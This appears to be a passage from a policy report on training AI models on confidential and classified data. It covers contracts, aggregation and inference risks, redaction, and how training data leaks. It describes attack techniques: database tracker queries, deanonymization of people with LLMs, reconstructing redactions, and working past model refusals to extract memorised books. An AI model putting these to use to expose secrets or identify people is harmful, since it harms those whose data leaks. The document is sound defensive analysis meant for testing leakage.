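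The settlement has good reason to treat training and use differently. A model can still learn from old rents how demand responds to price or season, but old rents reveal less about what a rival plans to charge next. The 12-month limit binds only RealPage, and builders in other industries should be careful about adopting it. Many flats are let for a year at a time, so a year-old rent is often out of date, but a defence supplier may hold the same price for a decade, so last year's figure could still be its current price. US antitrust agencies once offered a general safety zone in health care for certain exchanges of data more than three months old, but they withdrew it in 2023.

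Using the same software as a rival is not unlawful in itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade by each licensing the same pricing software. The claim on appeal did not rest on pooled confidential data. The competition risk comes from the information that competitors pass to each other through a shared model. Drug companies have used federated training, which keeps each firm's files on its own computers. This protects the files, but the competition problem remains if the shared model still reveals prices or plans.

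### Regulators and courts

A regulator may hold confidential data from every company in an industry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives drug companies' trial results and manufacturing methods, and in June 2025 it launched an AI assistant called Elsa to help staff read, write and summarise documents. The agency said that Elsa ran in a secure government cloud and that its models were not trained on data submitted by regulated companies.

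*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* helps to explain this cautious choice. Monsanto had given pesticide data to another regulator, which could then use it to assess rivals' applications. The Supreme Court held that such use could amount to taking Monsanto's property where the government had earlier promised confidentiality and exclusive use. A regulator that trained a model on one drug company's filings and then used it to assess a competitor's drug could face a comparable claim, even if the competitor never saw the model's answers.

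The caution may have made Elsa less useful. FDA employees told CNN in July 2025 that it could not access many relevant documents, including industry submissions, and that it sometimes made up studies. Letting Elsa retrieve filings when it answers a question would address the first complaint without training the model on them, provided that the system checks which filings each reviewer may open.

Rivals that sue each other must also exchange confidential internal documents. A protective order normally limits the use of those documents to the lawsuit. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order that requires each side to return or destroy protected material when the case ends, including "any other format reproducing or capturing any of the Protected Material". A law firm that fine-tuned a model on an opponent's documents would struggle to show that this wording didn't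 cover the model's weights. Reusing the model for another client would also breach the requirement to use the documents only for the lawsuit.

Some judges have begun to address AI directly. In *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), a federal court in Colorado barred the parties from putting confidential documents into an AI tool unless the provider's contract required it not to train on the documents, not to pass them to outsiders except as needed to run the service, and to delete them on request. The court recognised that this would rule out most free and cheap tools.

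A tool approved to handle government information does not automatically meet such duties. In *Large Language Models*, an article for military lawyers, DeLaCerda points out that the armed forces employ both the prosecutors and the defence lawyers in the same cases. If a tool approved for controlled unclassified information learned from its users' questions, it could reveal one side's strategy to the other without any data leaving the approved network. DeLaCerda does not consider removing the sensitive facts first a reliable solution, because it is often unclear which facts are sensitive and a model can't draft a useful argument without the facts of the case.

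### A maintenance model built from three manufacturers' records

Suppose a defence ministry flies helicopters with engines from three competing manufacturers, called Alder, Birch and Cedar. It wants to fine-tune a model on their fault records so that mechanics can describe a symptom and get a likely cause. The ministry buys on terms like those in US defence contracts. It obtained each company's records in a different way.

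| Manufacturer | Records and terms | May the ministry train on them? | May an AI company or another manufacturer have access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Detailed failure analyses of an engine it developed with its own money; limited rights | Probably, on ministry computers and for ministry staff | Only with Alder's written permission |
| Birch | Fault logs by the ministry's own mechanics, with extracts from Birch's maintenance manual; unlimited rights | Yes, after removing any manufacturing or process data | Yes, on the same condition |
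| Cedar | Test results shared under a 2018 confidentiality agreement, for an inquiry into cracked turbine blades | No, because training is outside the agreed purpose | No |

Alder's records are the hardest case to decide. The ministry can argue that training is internal use and that the analyses stay within government. But many military mechanics work for contractors, and letting them use the model takes Alder's knowledge outside the government. The model might also explain how to machine a replacement blade, and limited rights do not allow manufacture. The ministry should ask Alder for written permission, even if its lawyers think they could win a dispute without it, because it will need Alder's cooperation for as long as it flies the engine.

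Birch's logs are mostly safe, but a mechanic may have copied in a coating temperature that a Birch engineer mentioned on a visit. Someone who knows the engine should search the logs for such details before training.

Cedar's results may be the most valuable, since a test bench can show how an engine fails before one fails in the air. The ministry still has to leave them out of the training data unless Cedar agrees to this new purpose. If Cedar refuses but will let named engineers read the results, the ministry can keep them in a separate retrieval library.

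Even if all three manufacturers consented, the ministry would still have to decide who may use the model. Like the carmaker's design assistant, it could show a Birch technician a fix that Alder discovered. The official who gave Birch access could then have disclosed Alder's trade secret, and Alder might lose its advantage in the next competition for engines. The ministry should therefore let its own staff use the model first and give the manufacturers no access until it has tested what the model reveals.

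Competition law restricts the ministry less than it restricts the manufacturers. A buyer may compare its own suppliers' reliability, which can make them compete harder. The legal risk rises if the manufacturers can query the model, particularly about spare-part prices, repair costs or delivery times, because the answers would help each to predict the others' bids. A model that diagnoses faults doesn't need prices, so the ministry can remove them. It should also check whether the combined fault rates reveal how many helicopters are fit to fly, a number that may be classified even if no single record is.

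### What a new contract should state

The ministry can avoid most of this uncertainty in its next contracts with the manufacturers and the AI company. Each manufacturer's contract should identify the records, permit training on them for maintenance diagnosis, and require new consent for any other purpose, because a sentence permitting "AI use" would be too vague.

The contracts should explicitly cover the model's weights. In the June version of GSA's clause, as Letson and colleagues describe it, the government owned custom developments while the contractor kept its base models "in their original form". A fine-tuned model falls into both categories. One practical answer is for the AI company to put the new learning into an adapter, a small separate set of weights that works alongside the base model. The ministry can then own the adapter while the company keeps the base model. But the adapter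 is useless without the base model, and the licence in GSA's June draft lasted only as long as the contract, so the ministry should negotiate the right to keep running that version of the base model after the contract ends. The manufacturers need not own any weights, but they should have a say before the ministry moves the adapter to a new site or operator.

Derived data needs its own definition because the project will produce much more than a model. The definition should cover summaries, search indexes, artificial fault records based on real ones, copies of the model saved during training, and logs of questions and answers. The contract should follow the pattern of GSA's test for usage context and protect anything that reveals a manufacturer's confidential information, alone or combined with other material. It should also bar the AI company from using any of this to improve products for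 other customers.

The AI company may be unable to keep a promise to delete "all copies" of the data once training has changed the weights. The contract should therefore set separate duties for the files and the model. If Alder withdraws its records for a reason the contract allows, the AI company should delete the files and saved copies by a fixed date, and the ministry should either stop using the affected adapter or replace it with one trained without those records. The parties should agree in advance who pays for the retraining. They should also provide for court orders that override deletion. In 2025 a US court required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force for months.

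The contract should list who may use the model and exclude rival manufacturers' staff by default, including those who work as contractors at military depots. It should also forbid using the model's answers to prepare a bid or design a competing engine. If the ministry later wants to admit a rival's technicians, it should first share the relevant leakage results with the manufacturers whose records are in the model and get their written agreement. Some manufacturers may accept this more readily if they receive something in return, such as the model's findings on their own engines.

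The ministry also needs to know when the AI company changes the base model, since leakage test results for one version may not hold for the next. GSA's June draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, and to provide access to the new one during an evaluation period. Law Zava recommends that private buyers copy this combination of notice, access and their own tests. The manufacturers' contracts should require the ministry to repeat the leakage tests during the evaluation period, and to keep the old version running if the new one fails.

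## Finding secrets that appear only when data are combined

Files can be unsafe to combine in a training set even when each one is approved for use. A defence ministry's unclassified repair records, for example, could together reveal how many of its helicopters are fit to fly.

### Aggregation and inference

Database researchers studied this problem long before language models existed. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues' *NCSC Technical Report* (1996), written for the US National Computer Security Center, defines two related problems: aggregation, when a collection needs a higher classification than any item in it, and inference, when someone deduces a secret from items they are allowed to see. Officials often restrict a collection because they fear inference, but someone can also infer a secret from just two documents and some common knowledge.

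The traditional example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified, but the whole book is classified. Ashby and colleagues point out that the agency must first decide what it wants to protect, which could be its total number of staff, the size of each office or the identities of people with special skills. If the size of each office is the secret, deleting the names won't hide it.

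Sometimes the secret is the link between two facts, such as an employee's name and salary, or a company and the agency that secretly employs it. A database designer can store the link separately under a higher classification label. Collections of similar records, such as a telephone book, are harder to protect because it is hard to say how many entries are too many. The US Army treated facts about each of its units as unclassified but the full list of units as classified. Even if the combat units were removed from the list, a reader might be able to estimate the army's strength from the number of communications units.

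The US remedy is classification by compilation. Under section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items, however large, only if together the items reveal an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must itself meet the normal standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. The Mack Institute, a business research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a satellite image of a field, which may need no protection on its own but may become highly classified once someone adds the date, time, location and details of the satellite's orbit.

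The builder of a model can't always decide whether a compilation should be classified. Under the regulations in the eCFR, staff may classify a compilation only where existing guidance covers it. If the combination reveals something new that may need classification, they must refer it to an official with original classification authority. A contractor who finds such a combination while preparing training data should protect it as classified in the meantime. When someone without that authority originates information they believe needs classifying, the order gives the responsible agency 30 days to decide.

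Companies can also own secrets that exist only in combination. US trade secret law expressly covers compilations, and EU law protects information whose "precise configuration" is not generally known. A manufacturer might combine ten published techniques into a process that no rival has worked out. A model trained on the manufacturer's factory records could reveal that process.

### Deducing one record from permitted totals

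A database that releases only statistics can also reveal individual records. In 1979 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning and two colleagues showed how a user could extract these records using permitted queries. Suppose a payroll database covers 200 people and blocks totals for groups of fewer than 10 or more than 190. Only one of the 40 people in the Baghdad office speaks Farsi. A user requests the office's total pay, then the total pay of the 39 who don't speak Farsi. The database returns both totals, and the difference between them is the Farsi speaker's salary.

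Denning and her colleagues called a group that makes such a calculation possible a tracker. They also showed that a single general tracker can serve for many targets. Let *n* be the number of people in the database, *k* the smallest group it will answer about, and *T* any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members. If *q* stands for total pay, the user can find the total for a forbidden small group *C*:

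*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(*T*) − *q*(not *T*)

*T* could be everyone hired before 2015, if that group is the right size. The first two totals together include every employee's pay once and the pay of the members of *C* a second time. Subtracting the whole payroll therefore leaves only the pay of *C*. Every question concerns a group large enough for the database to answer.

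*Secure Databases* (1979) describes the general problem using two sets, the facts a user is not allowed to know and the facts the user already knows. Each answer adds to the known facts, and security fails once any fact is in both sets, so checking each answer separately is not enough.

Many database researchers simplified the problem by considering only facts stored in the database. Ashby and colleagues warn that real adversaries also use common knowledge, specialist knowledge and even the absence of an expected record. A language model has learned a great deal about the world before it is given any restricted file, so its builder can't safely make the same simplification.

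### Too many combinations to review by hand

A human reviewer cannot check every combination in a large training set. Ten thousand documents make 49,995,000 pairs (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2) and more than 166 billion groups of three. A reviewer who spent one minute on each pair and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 417 years to check the pairs alone.

Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to recognise a dangerous combination. The Canisius University blog post describes a training set of troop movement reports, sensor readings from the same place and dates, and technical documents about the sensor. Someone who compared all three might learn which movements the sensor misses. A specialist in only one of these subjects could easily overlook this.

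### What models deduce from text they read

Language models make such deductions cheap. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer attributes such as location, age and income. In an illustrative comment, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. On the real profiles, GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' labels 85.5 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labour. The researchers assigned those labels by reading the profiles carefully, and some could be wrong.

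They then used a commercial tool to remove places, names, dates and similar details from the text. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 per cent to about 55 per cent. Across all the attributes tested on the cleaned text, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest cases but only 8 on the hardest. Removing obvious details therefore gives the least protection against the deductions that a human reviewer is most likely to miss.

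Later studies went from guessing people's attributes to identifying them by name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. An AI agent with web search named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 per person. All the users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

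Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts from a few facts about a person, such as a name and employer. It produced profiles within ten minutes for under $3, and they were more than 90 per cent accurate. They also describe how an agent could identify an anonymous student who posts an acceptance email for a conference paper, with the name hidden, and separately mentions food near campus. The food post reveals the city. If the city has only one university, the agent can search the conference's public list of papers for a first author from that university.

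An intelligence agency faces the same risk if it replaces a human source's name with a codename before training. The reports may still show when the source travelled, which meetings the source attended and which documents the source could see. Together, those details may fit only one person.

### What models learn from scattered training data

In the studies above, the models had the clues in their prompts or could search for them. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could combine clues during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and one of five hidden cities with names such as "City 50337". They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden ones, and added noise to the distances.

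No training example gave a hidden city's real name. After training the model, the researchers asked it which city each placeholder name stood for, without including the distances in the prompt. It answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the hidden city's country and food.

Another of their five tasks more closely resembles the repair records. The researchers trained each model on individual flips of one coin, which landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often stated the probability inaccurately, but for all eight GPT-4 models and 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models, the researchers could tell from the answers which coin the model had trained on. A model might similarly learn a fleet's failure rate from records that individually contain almost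 no information about it.

Results varied widely between tasks, and the researchers thought 2024 models were unlikely to manage the more complex deductions that matter for safety. Those models are now old, however, and GPT-4 consistently did better than GPT-3.5. The researchers also noted that their synthetic data was more uniform than ordinary text. Repair logs are fairly uniform too, since the same aircraft number may appear in hundreds of similar entries.

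In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found a limit to models' ability to combine facts from separate documents. They taught four models invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. When asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse without written reasoning, the models did no better than chance. They did much better when they could write out the steps. The models also combined facts without written steps if both had appeared in the same training document, or if they had learned one of them in pretraining.

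This limit gives an agency little protection. Many current systems reason in writing before they answer, and users can ask a model to do so. Even without written reasoning, a model may combine one restricted fact with one public fact. The January 2026 blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions without written reasoning. Those questions used facts the model already knew, so the results do not show that it could combine two newly taught secrets.

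Two other lines of research give builders more to check. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about later data. An agency that trains a model in stages should therefore check each new batch of files against what the model has already learned. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models only to make choices, such as always taking the riskier option. Some of the models could then describe themselves as risky. A model trained on past visa decisions might similarly reveal the secret criteria behind them, and one trained on a company's bids might reveal its pricing rule.

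### Inferring redacted text

Klein (2024) argues in *AI and Declassification* that adversaries could use language models to guess what officials have removed from public documents. Models learn by predicting text, and filling in a redaction is a similar task. The surrounding words provide context, and the size of the redaction indicates the length of the missing text. A foreign intelligence service could also fine-tune a model on stolen US documents. If it had both the original and redacted versions of some documents, it could train the model to reconstruct what officials usually remove. Most of the guesses might be wrong, but analysts could investigate the promising ones.

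Klein, a former chair of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, presents an argument without experimental evidence. The closest evidence comes from Lermen and colleagues, who tested their agent on partly redacted interviews published by Anthropic. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists correctly, although the researchers could not confirm the matches with certainty. The scientists' published papers helped to identify them. A secret surveillance method may have no such public trace, so this result does not show that a model could recover it.

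Researchers measure the strength of a redaction in several ways. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) proposes having a model generate plausible versions of the original text. If it produces many different ones, the redaction probably hides more. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) measures the share of removed words or word fragments that a model recovers. That score can mislead, because a single recovered name may reveal the whole secret but barely raise the score, and a correct paraphrase may not count at all. The attacking model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so a redaction that withstood it might fail against a newer model.

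Redaction is better measured by counting facts than by counting words. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) lists 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from 514 personal, corporate and government texts. It measures how well models remove the statements that a given security policy prohibits while preserving the rest. More advanced models removed more of the prohibited information, but preserving the harmless information remained difficult.

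If a training set must include redacted documents, the builder can replace each blacked-out passage with a short general description in square brackets. This hides the length of the missing text, and two Canadian oversight bodies do it in their public reports. The builder should avoid training on both the original and redacted versions of a document, since the model might learn to undo redactions.

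### Checking a training set before use

The ministry should begin by listing the facts it needs to protect. US classification guides can help because they must state precisely which information needs protection. The ministry's list might include the number of helicopters fit to fly at each base, and the engine suppliers could add their own secrets. For each fact, the ministry should write a question, the correct answer and how close a guess would have to be to cause harm. For example, an estimate within three aircraft might be harmful, but one within thirty might not. The list collects many secrets in one place, so the ministry must test the data on a system approved for all of them.

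The next step is to search for documents that bear on each question, which takes far less work than comparing every pair. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues combined search with reasoning to match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. When they allowed only 1 per cent of the matches to be wrong, search alone found 4.4 per cent of the true matches. Having a model reason about the best candidates raised this to 45.1 per cent. Search can still miss indirect clues, such as fuel orders that fall when helicopters are grounded. The ministry should therefore ask experienced maintenance and intelligence staff what signs they would look for, and trace dates, places and part numbers that appear in more than one file.

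A strong model should then try to answer the questions using the selected documents, public information and written reasoning. The ministry should also put the questions to the same model without the documents, to find out which ones it could already answer or guess. For large sets of similar records, it can repeat the test with 10, 25 and 50 per cent of them to see what share makes the model's estimates dangerously accurate.

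Testing only what a model can deduce from its prompt may miss patterns that it would learn in training. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning on thousands, although they did not let the prompted model reason in writing. The ministry should also fine-tune a trial model on an isolated system and ask it the same questions. It should record refusals separately from failed attempts, because an adversary might use a model that doesn't refuse. In the interview test by Lermen and colleagues, 22 of the 33 attempts ended in a refusal or no answer.

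If a model infers a protected fact, the ministry can withhold some data, make it less precise or reclassify the collection. For example, it could leave out the dates when helicopters returned to service, because mechanics don't need them to diagnose a fault. It could replace exact dates with years, and the name of each base with its climate, so the model could still learn that sand or salt damages engines. If mechanics need the precise data, the official responsible for classification must decide whether to classify the whole collection at a higher level.

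The ministry should repeat the test after each change, because the remaining records may reveal the fact in another way. It should also finish testing before anyone uses the model. The Canisius University blog post discusses using a Top Secret model to check a Secret model's answers. If the checker found Top Secret information in an answer, the Secret model would have to be treated as Top Secret and taken offline.

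### The objection that anything could be classified

The mosaic argument in US law is that an adversary can assemble harmless pieces of information into a damaging picture. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted that even seemingly harmless details could help expose an intelligence source. Critics object that the argument has no clear limit, since almost any fact might complete some picture. The legal scholar David Pozen argued in 2005 that such claims can be speculative and hard to disprove, and that courts should examine them more closely.

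Courts have also disagreed about the argument. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected the government's attempt to close a whole category of deportation hearings after the September 11 attacks. It warned that the same reasoning could justify closing any public hearing. Another appeals court allowed the closures later that year.

Restrictions on large collections of similar records also face a technical objection. According to Ashby and colleagues, some researchers considered them "fundamentally unsound". If anyone may see the individual entries in a telephone book, a patient adversary can collect them and rebuild the book. Ashby and colleagues describe the restrictions as a compromise, because treating every entry as secret would make ordinary work impractical.

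The Obama administration's order requires officials to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and bars them from classifying information when the need is in significant doubt. They also may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But the regulations in the eCFR do not require a written description of the damage at the time of the decision. The official must be able to provide one if someone challenges the decision, so a poorly justified classification may remain in place until then.

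Language models strengthen the mosaic argument by making secrets easier to deduce. Lawrence also reported a concern that faster declassification with AI could give adversaries more pieces to combine. Even so, Klein opposes a drastic cut in what the government releases, because secrecy would damage public trust. Models also help test officials' claims. An official who wants to classify a collection should name the protected fact and show how someone could deduce it from the items. If a strong model and an experienced analyst both fail to deduce it, the official should need a specific reason to believe that an adversary could succeed.

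A builder can reasonably leave a suspicious file out of the training data on weaker evidence than would be needed to classify it. Leaving the file out does not classify it or stop authorised readers from using it, so a mistake does much less harm than wrongly classifying the file.

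## Testing what a trained model reveals of its data

Removing dangerous combinations from a training set can leave other sensitive information in it. The ministry's screened repair records still contain manufacturers' secrets, and the agency's reports still identify its sources. After training a model on such files, the builder has to measure what users could extract from it.

### Four kinds of leak

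A model can reproduce text from its training data, word for word or nearly so, and researchers call the recovery of this text extraction. A model's behaviour can also reveal membership, which means that a particular record was in the training data, even if none of the record's contents are recovered. This does harm when the record's presence is secret, as with a company named in a set of fraud investigations.

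Properties of the whole dataset can leak too, such as the share of repair records that describe a grounded helicopter. A model's output can also reveal a fact from a file in words that appear nowhere in the file.

For most secrets, the main risk is that a model reveals the facts in paraphrase. The officer on the Iraq desk can learn who a source is without seeing the report's exact wording. Exact text matters for passwords, coordinates and formulas, where one wrong character can make the leak useless, and properties of the dataset matter for secrets that arise by compilation. Reproduced text is still the easiest leak to study, because a program can easily compare two strings, but a person has to judge whether a paraphrase gives a secret away.

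*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts both near-verbatim and semantic matches between a model's output and its training questions. The near-verbatim count allows only small changes of wording. The semantic count includes output that keeps the content of a training question but changes the wording or the numbers. A tester looking for secrets would need a stricter rule about numbers, since a coating temperature that is wrong by 200 degrees reveals little.

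### Why models memorise

During training, a model can finish many sentences in a repair log from general knowledge of English and engines, but it can predict a part's serial number only by memorising it from the log. Training therefore pushes the model towards storing rare details, although a detail that appears only once may get too few updates to be memorised.

Repeating an item in the training data gives a model more updates on it, and so more chances to memorise it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers. Each item appeared between 1 and 50 times, and the models went through the data three times. They then gave each model the text that came before an item and checked whether the model reproduced the item. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16 per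 cent of the items that appeared five times, 64 per cent of those that appeared ten times and 95 per cent of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none at ten copies and 62 per cent at fifty, so a builder can't assume that a safe number of copies for one model will be safe for another.

Some items might be easier to remember than others, so the researchers also trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 items, repeated at several frequencies. It supplied none of them when each appeared once and 98 per cent when each appeared fifty times.

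Larger models have more room for such details. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so anything a model could predict about them had to come from memory. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, they memorised individual samples until they ran out of room, then stored less about each one and relied more on general patterns. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with other models and got 0.78 bits per weight.

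More passes through the data also increase the risk. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained one small model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. They tested how well an attacker could tell training examples from other text, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.62 after one pass and 0.74 after two. In another model, it rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

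### Extracting text, from stray passages to whole books

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract hundreds of word-for-word training passages from a language model just by querying it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that some of these passages were rare and sensitive. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had trained it to act as an assistant. Their longest passage was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

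Most of this research measured average rates across a training set. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of a particular book a model had stored. They tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights are public. They moved a window of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) through each book, ten characters at a time. For each window, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

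*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even if the model gives every correct token a 90 per cent chance, *p* is only about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in a thousand tries. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

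Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of the passages sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. About 91 per cent of the Harry Potter text lay in passages that the model had at least a 1 per cent chance of reproducing, compared with 0.4 per cent of the novel *Sandman Slim*. Similarly, an agency could report a low average leakage rate for a model that has stored one much-copied document in full. It should therefore report results file by file, starting with the files whose disclosure would do the most harm.

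Commercial models add refusals and output filters, but these don't always stop a model from reproducing its training data. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They had to get round refusals in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Most runs on other books recovered 10 per cent or less.

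GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers extracted more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, so a refusal is weak evidence that the text is missing from the weights.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between what a model outputs and what it has stored. GPT-4o at first reproduced no passage longer than 26 words from any of 81 test books. After further fine-tuning on other text, GPT-4o and two other commercial models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some test books. Much of that total consisted of matches only five to nine words long, but the longest exceeded 460 words. A builder should therefore test the model with its filters off, and test again after any later fine-tuning. Permission to fine-tune a model may also give a user access to text that the model would otherwise refuse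 to produce.

These studies mostly count matching words, so they miss paraphrase. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the output scored zero, yet it named characters from the opening and described a fight between them. The model may have learned the plot from public summaries. But if the book had been a secret report, a reader could have learned its main events from an answer that the test scored as zero.

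### Membership and properties of the dataset

The strongest membership tests compare the target model with many similar models, some trained with the record in question and some without it. Training these models takes a lot of computation, so earlier researchers had mostly used weaker tests or small models. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, the largest with a billion weights, and their test never scored above 0.7 under ordinary pretraining conditions.

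Of the 1,000 examples that the test rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, which is still better than the 500 or so expected from guessing. But none of the 713 was practical to extract. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 tries for a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the most exposed one. Morris and colleagues also had models for which they could tell almost perfectly whether an example was in the training data, with a score of 0.97, but they could extract nothing.

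The weak results on pretrained models give little reason to think that a small specialised model is safe from membership inference. Morris and colleagues found that membership becomes easier to infer as the dataset shrinks. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, their test scored 0.55 with 171 million training samples and 0.96 with 19 million.

A membership test also can't replace an extraction test. Noor and colleagues checked whether a strong membership measure could predict which addresses and numbers from its training data a model would reproduce. The measure scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

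Properties of the dataset as a whole need another test. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models on sets of 6,500 medical conversations in which women made up 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients. They estimated that proportion by having each model write new conversations and counting how many of the invented patients were women. For Llama 3, trained on both sides of the conversation, the estimates were off by about one percentage point on average. Five hundred invented conversations were enough to bring the error below two points.

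The result depended on how the models were trained. When Llama 3 was trained to produce only the doctor's replies, the same method's estimates were off by 6 to 24 percentage points. Asking the model directly for the percentage also worked badly, so a tester who asks for a secret total and gets a wrong answer has learned very little. Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect a model, doesn't aim to hide such totals.

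The ministry could easily run the same test by having its model write 500 fault reports and comparing their mix of bases, faults and grounded aircraft with the mix in the real records. If the two are close, a mechanic could estimate the fleet's readiness from the model's output in an afternoon. A follow-up paper, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), reports that further training can shift a model's output towards a ratio the owner chooses. Given what Liu and colleagues found about hidden text, the ministry should check whether later fine-tuning restores the true ratio.

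### Why a small restricted set can leak more

The capacity figures help to explain why fine-tuning is risky. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights could store 28.8 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token, so the model can store only a tiny part of its training text exactly.

Suppose an agency fine-tunes the same model on 10,000 reports of about 1,000 tokens each. The model's capacity is then 2,880 bits per token, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 128,000. Even if pretraining has used 95 per cent of the capacity, and the lower estimate of 0.78 bits per weight is right, about 31 bits per token remain. The model therefore has room for every report, though this doesn't prove that it has stored them. When Morris and colleagues trained models from scratch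 on very small sets of text, they could extract every sample by supplying its first 32 tokens.

Common fine-tuning practice adds to the risk. Developers often pretrain with a single pass through the data but fine-tune with several. Fine-tuning also comes last, and Hayes and colleagues found that examples seen late in training were easier to identify. Restricted files also repeat material, since one report quotes another and a source's codename may appear in hundreds of files.

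Pretraining a model with differential privacy doesn't protect files added later, because the formal guarantee covers only the pretraining data. VaultGemma, one of the four models that Noor and colleagues tested, was pretrained this way. After ordinary fine-tuning, it still supplied 46 per cent of the items that had appeared fifty times.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that training data was hard to extract from models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common way to train an adapter. Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, but extracted most of the heavily repeated items from some models. Their test was harsher because they repeated the items deliberately and prompted the model with the exact words that preceded each one. Using an adapter therefore doesn't guarantee that the training data is safe from extraction.

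*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared in the training data was a poor guide to whether a model had memorised it. The apparent conflict with Noor and colleagues may arise because they set the number of copies themselves, while in ordinary data a frequent detail may also differ from a rare one in its length, format or surroundings. Repetition probably increases memorisation, but a builder can't find the exposed details just by counting copies. The 2026 study also found that extraction rates differed between languages after the same training, so an agency with reports in Arabic and Farsi should test in both.

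Noor and colleagues show that a small set can leak heavily. They didn't include the same items in pretraining for comparison, so it is uncertain how much more the set leaks than pretraining data.

### Planting markers before training

A builder can measure memorisation directly by adding random strings, called canaries, to the training data. Because the strings are random, the model could only have learned them from that data. The builder repeats some canaries more often than others to see how many copies it takes for the model to memorise one.

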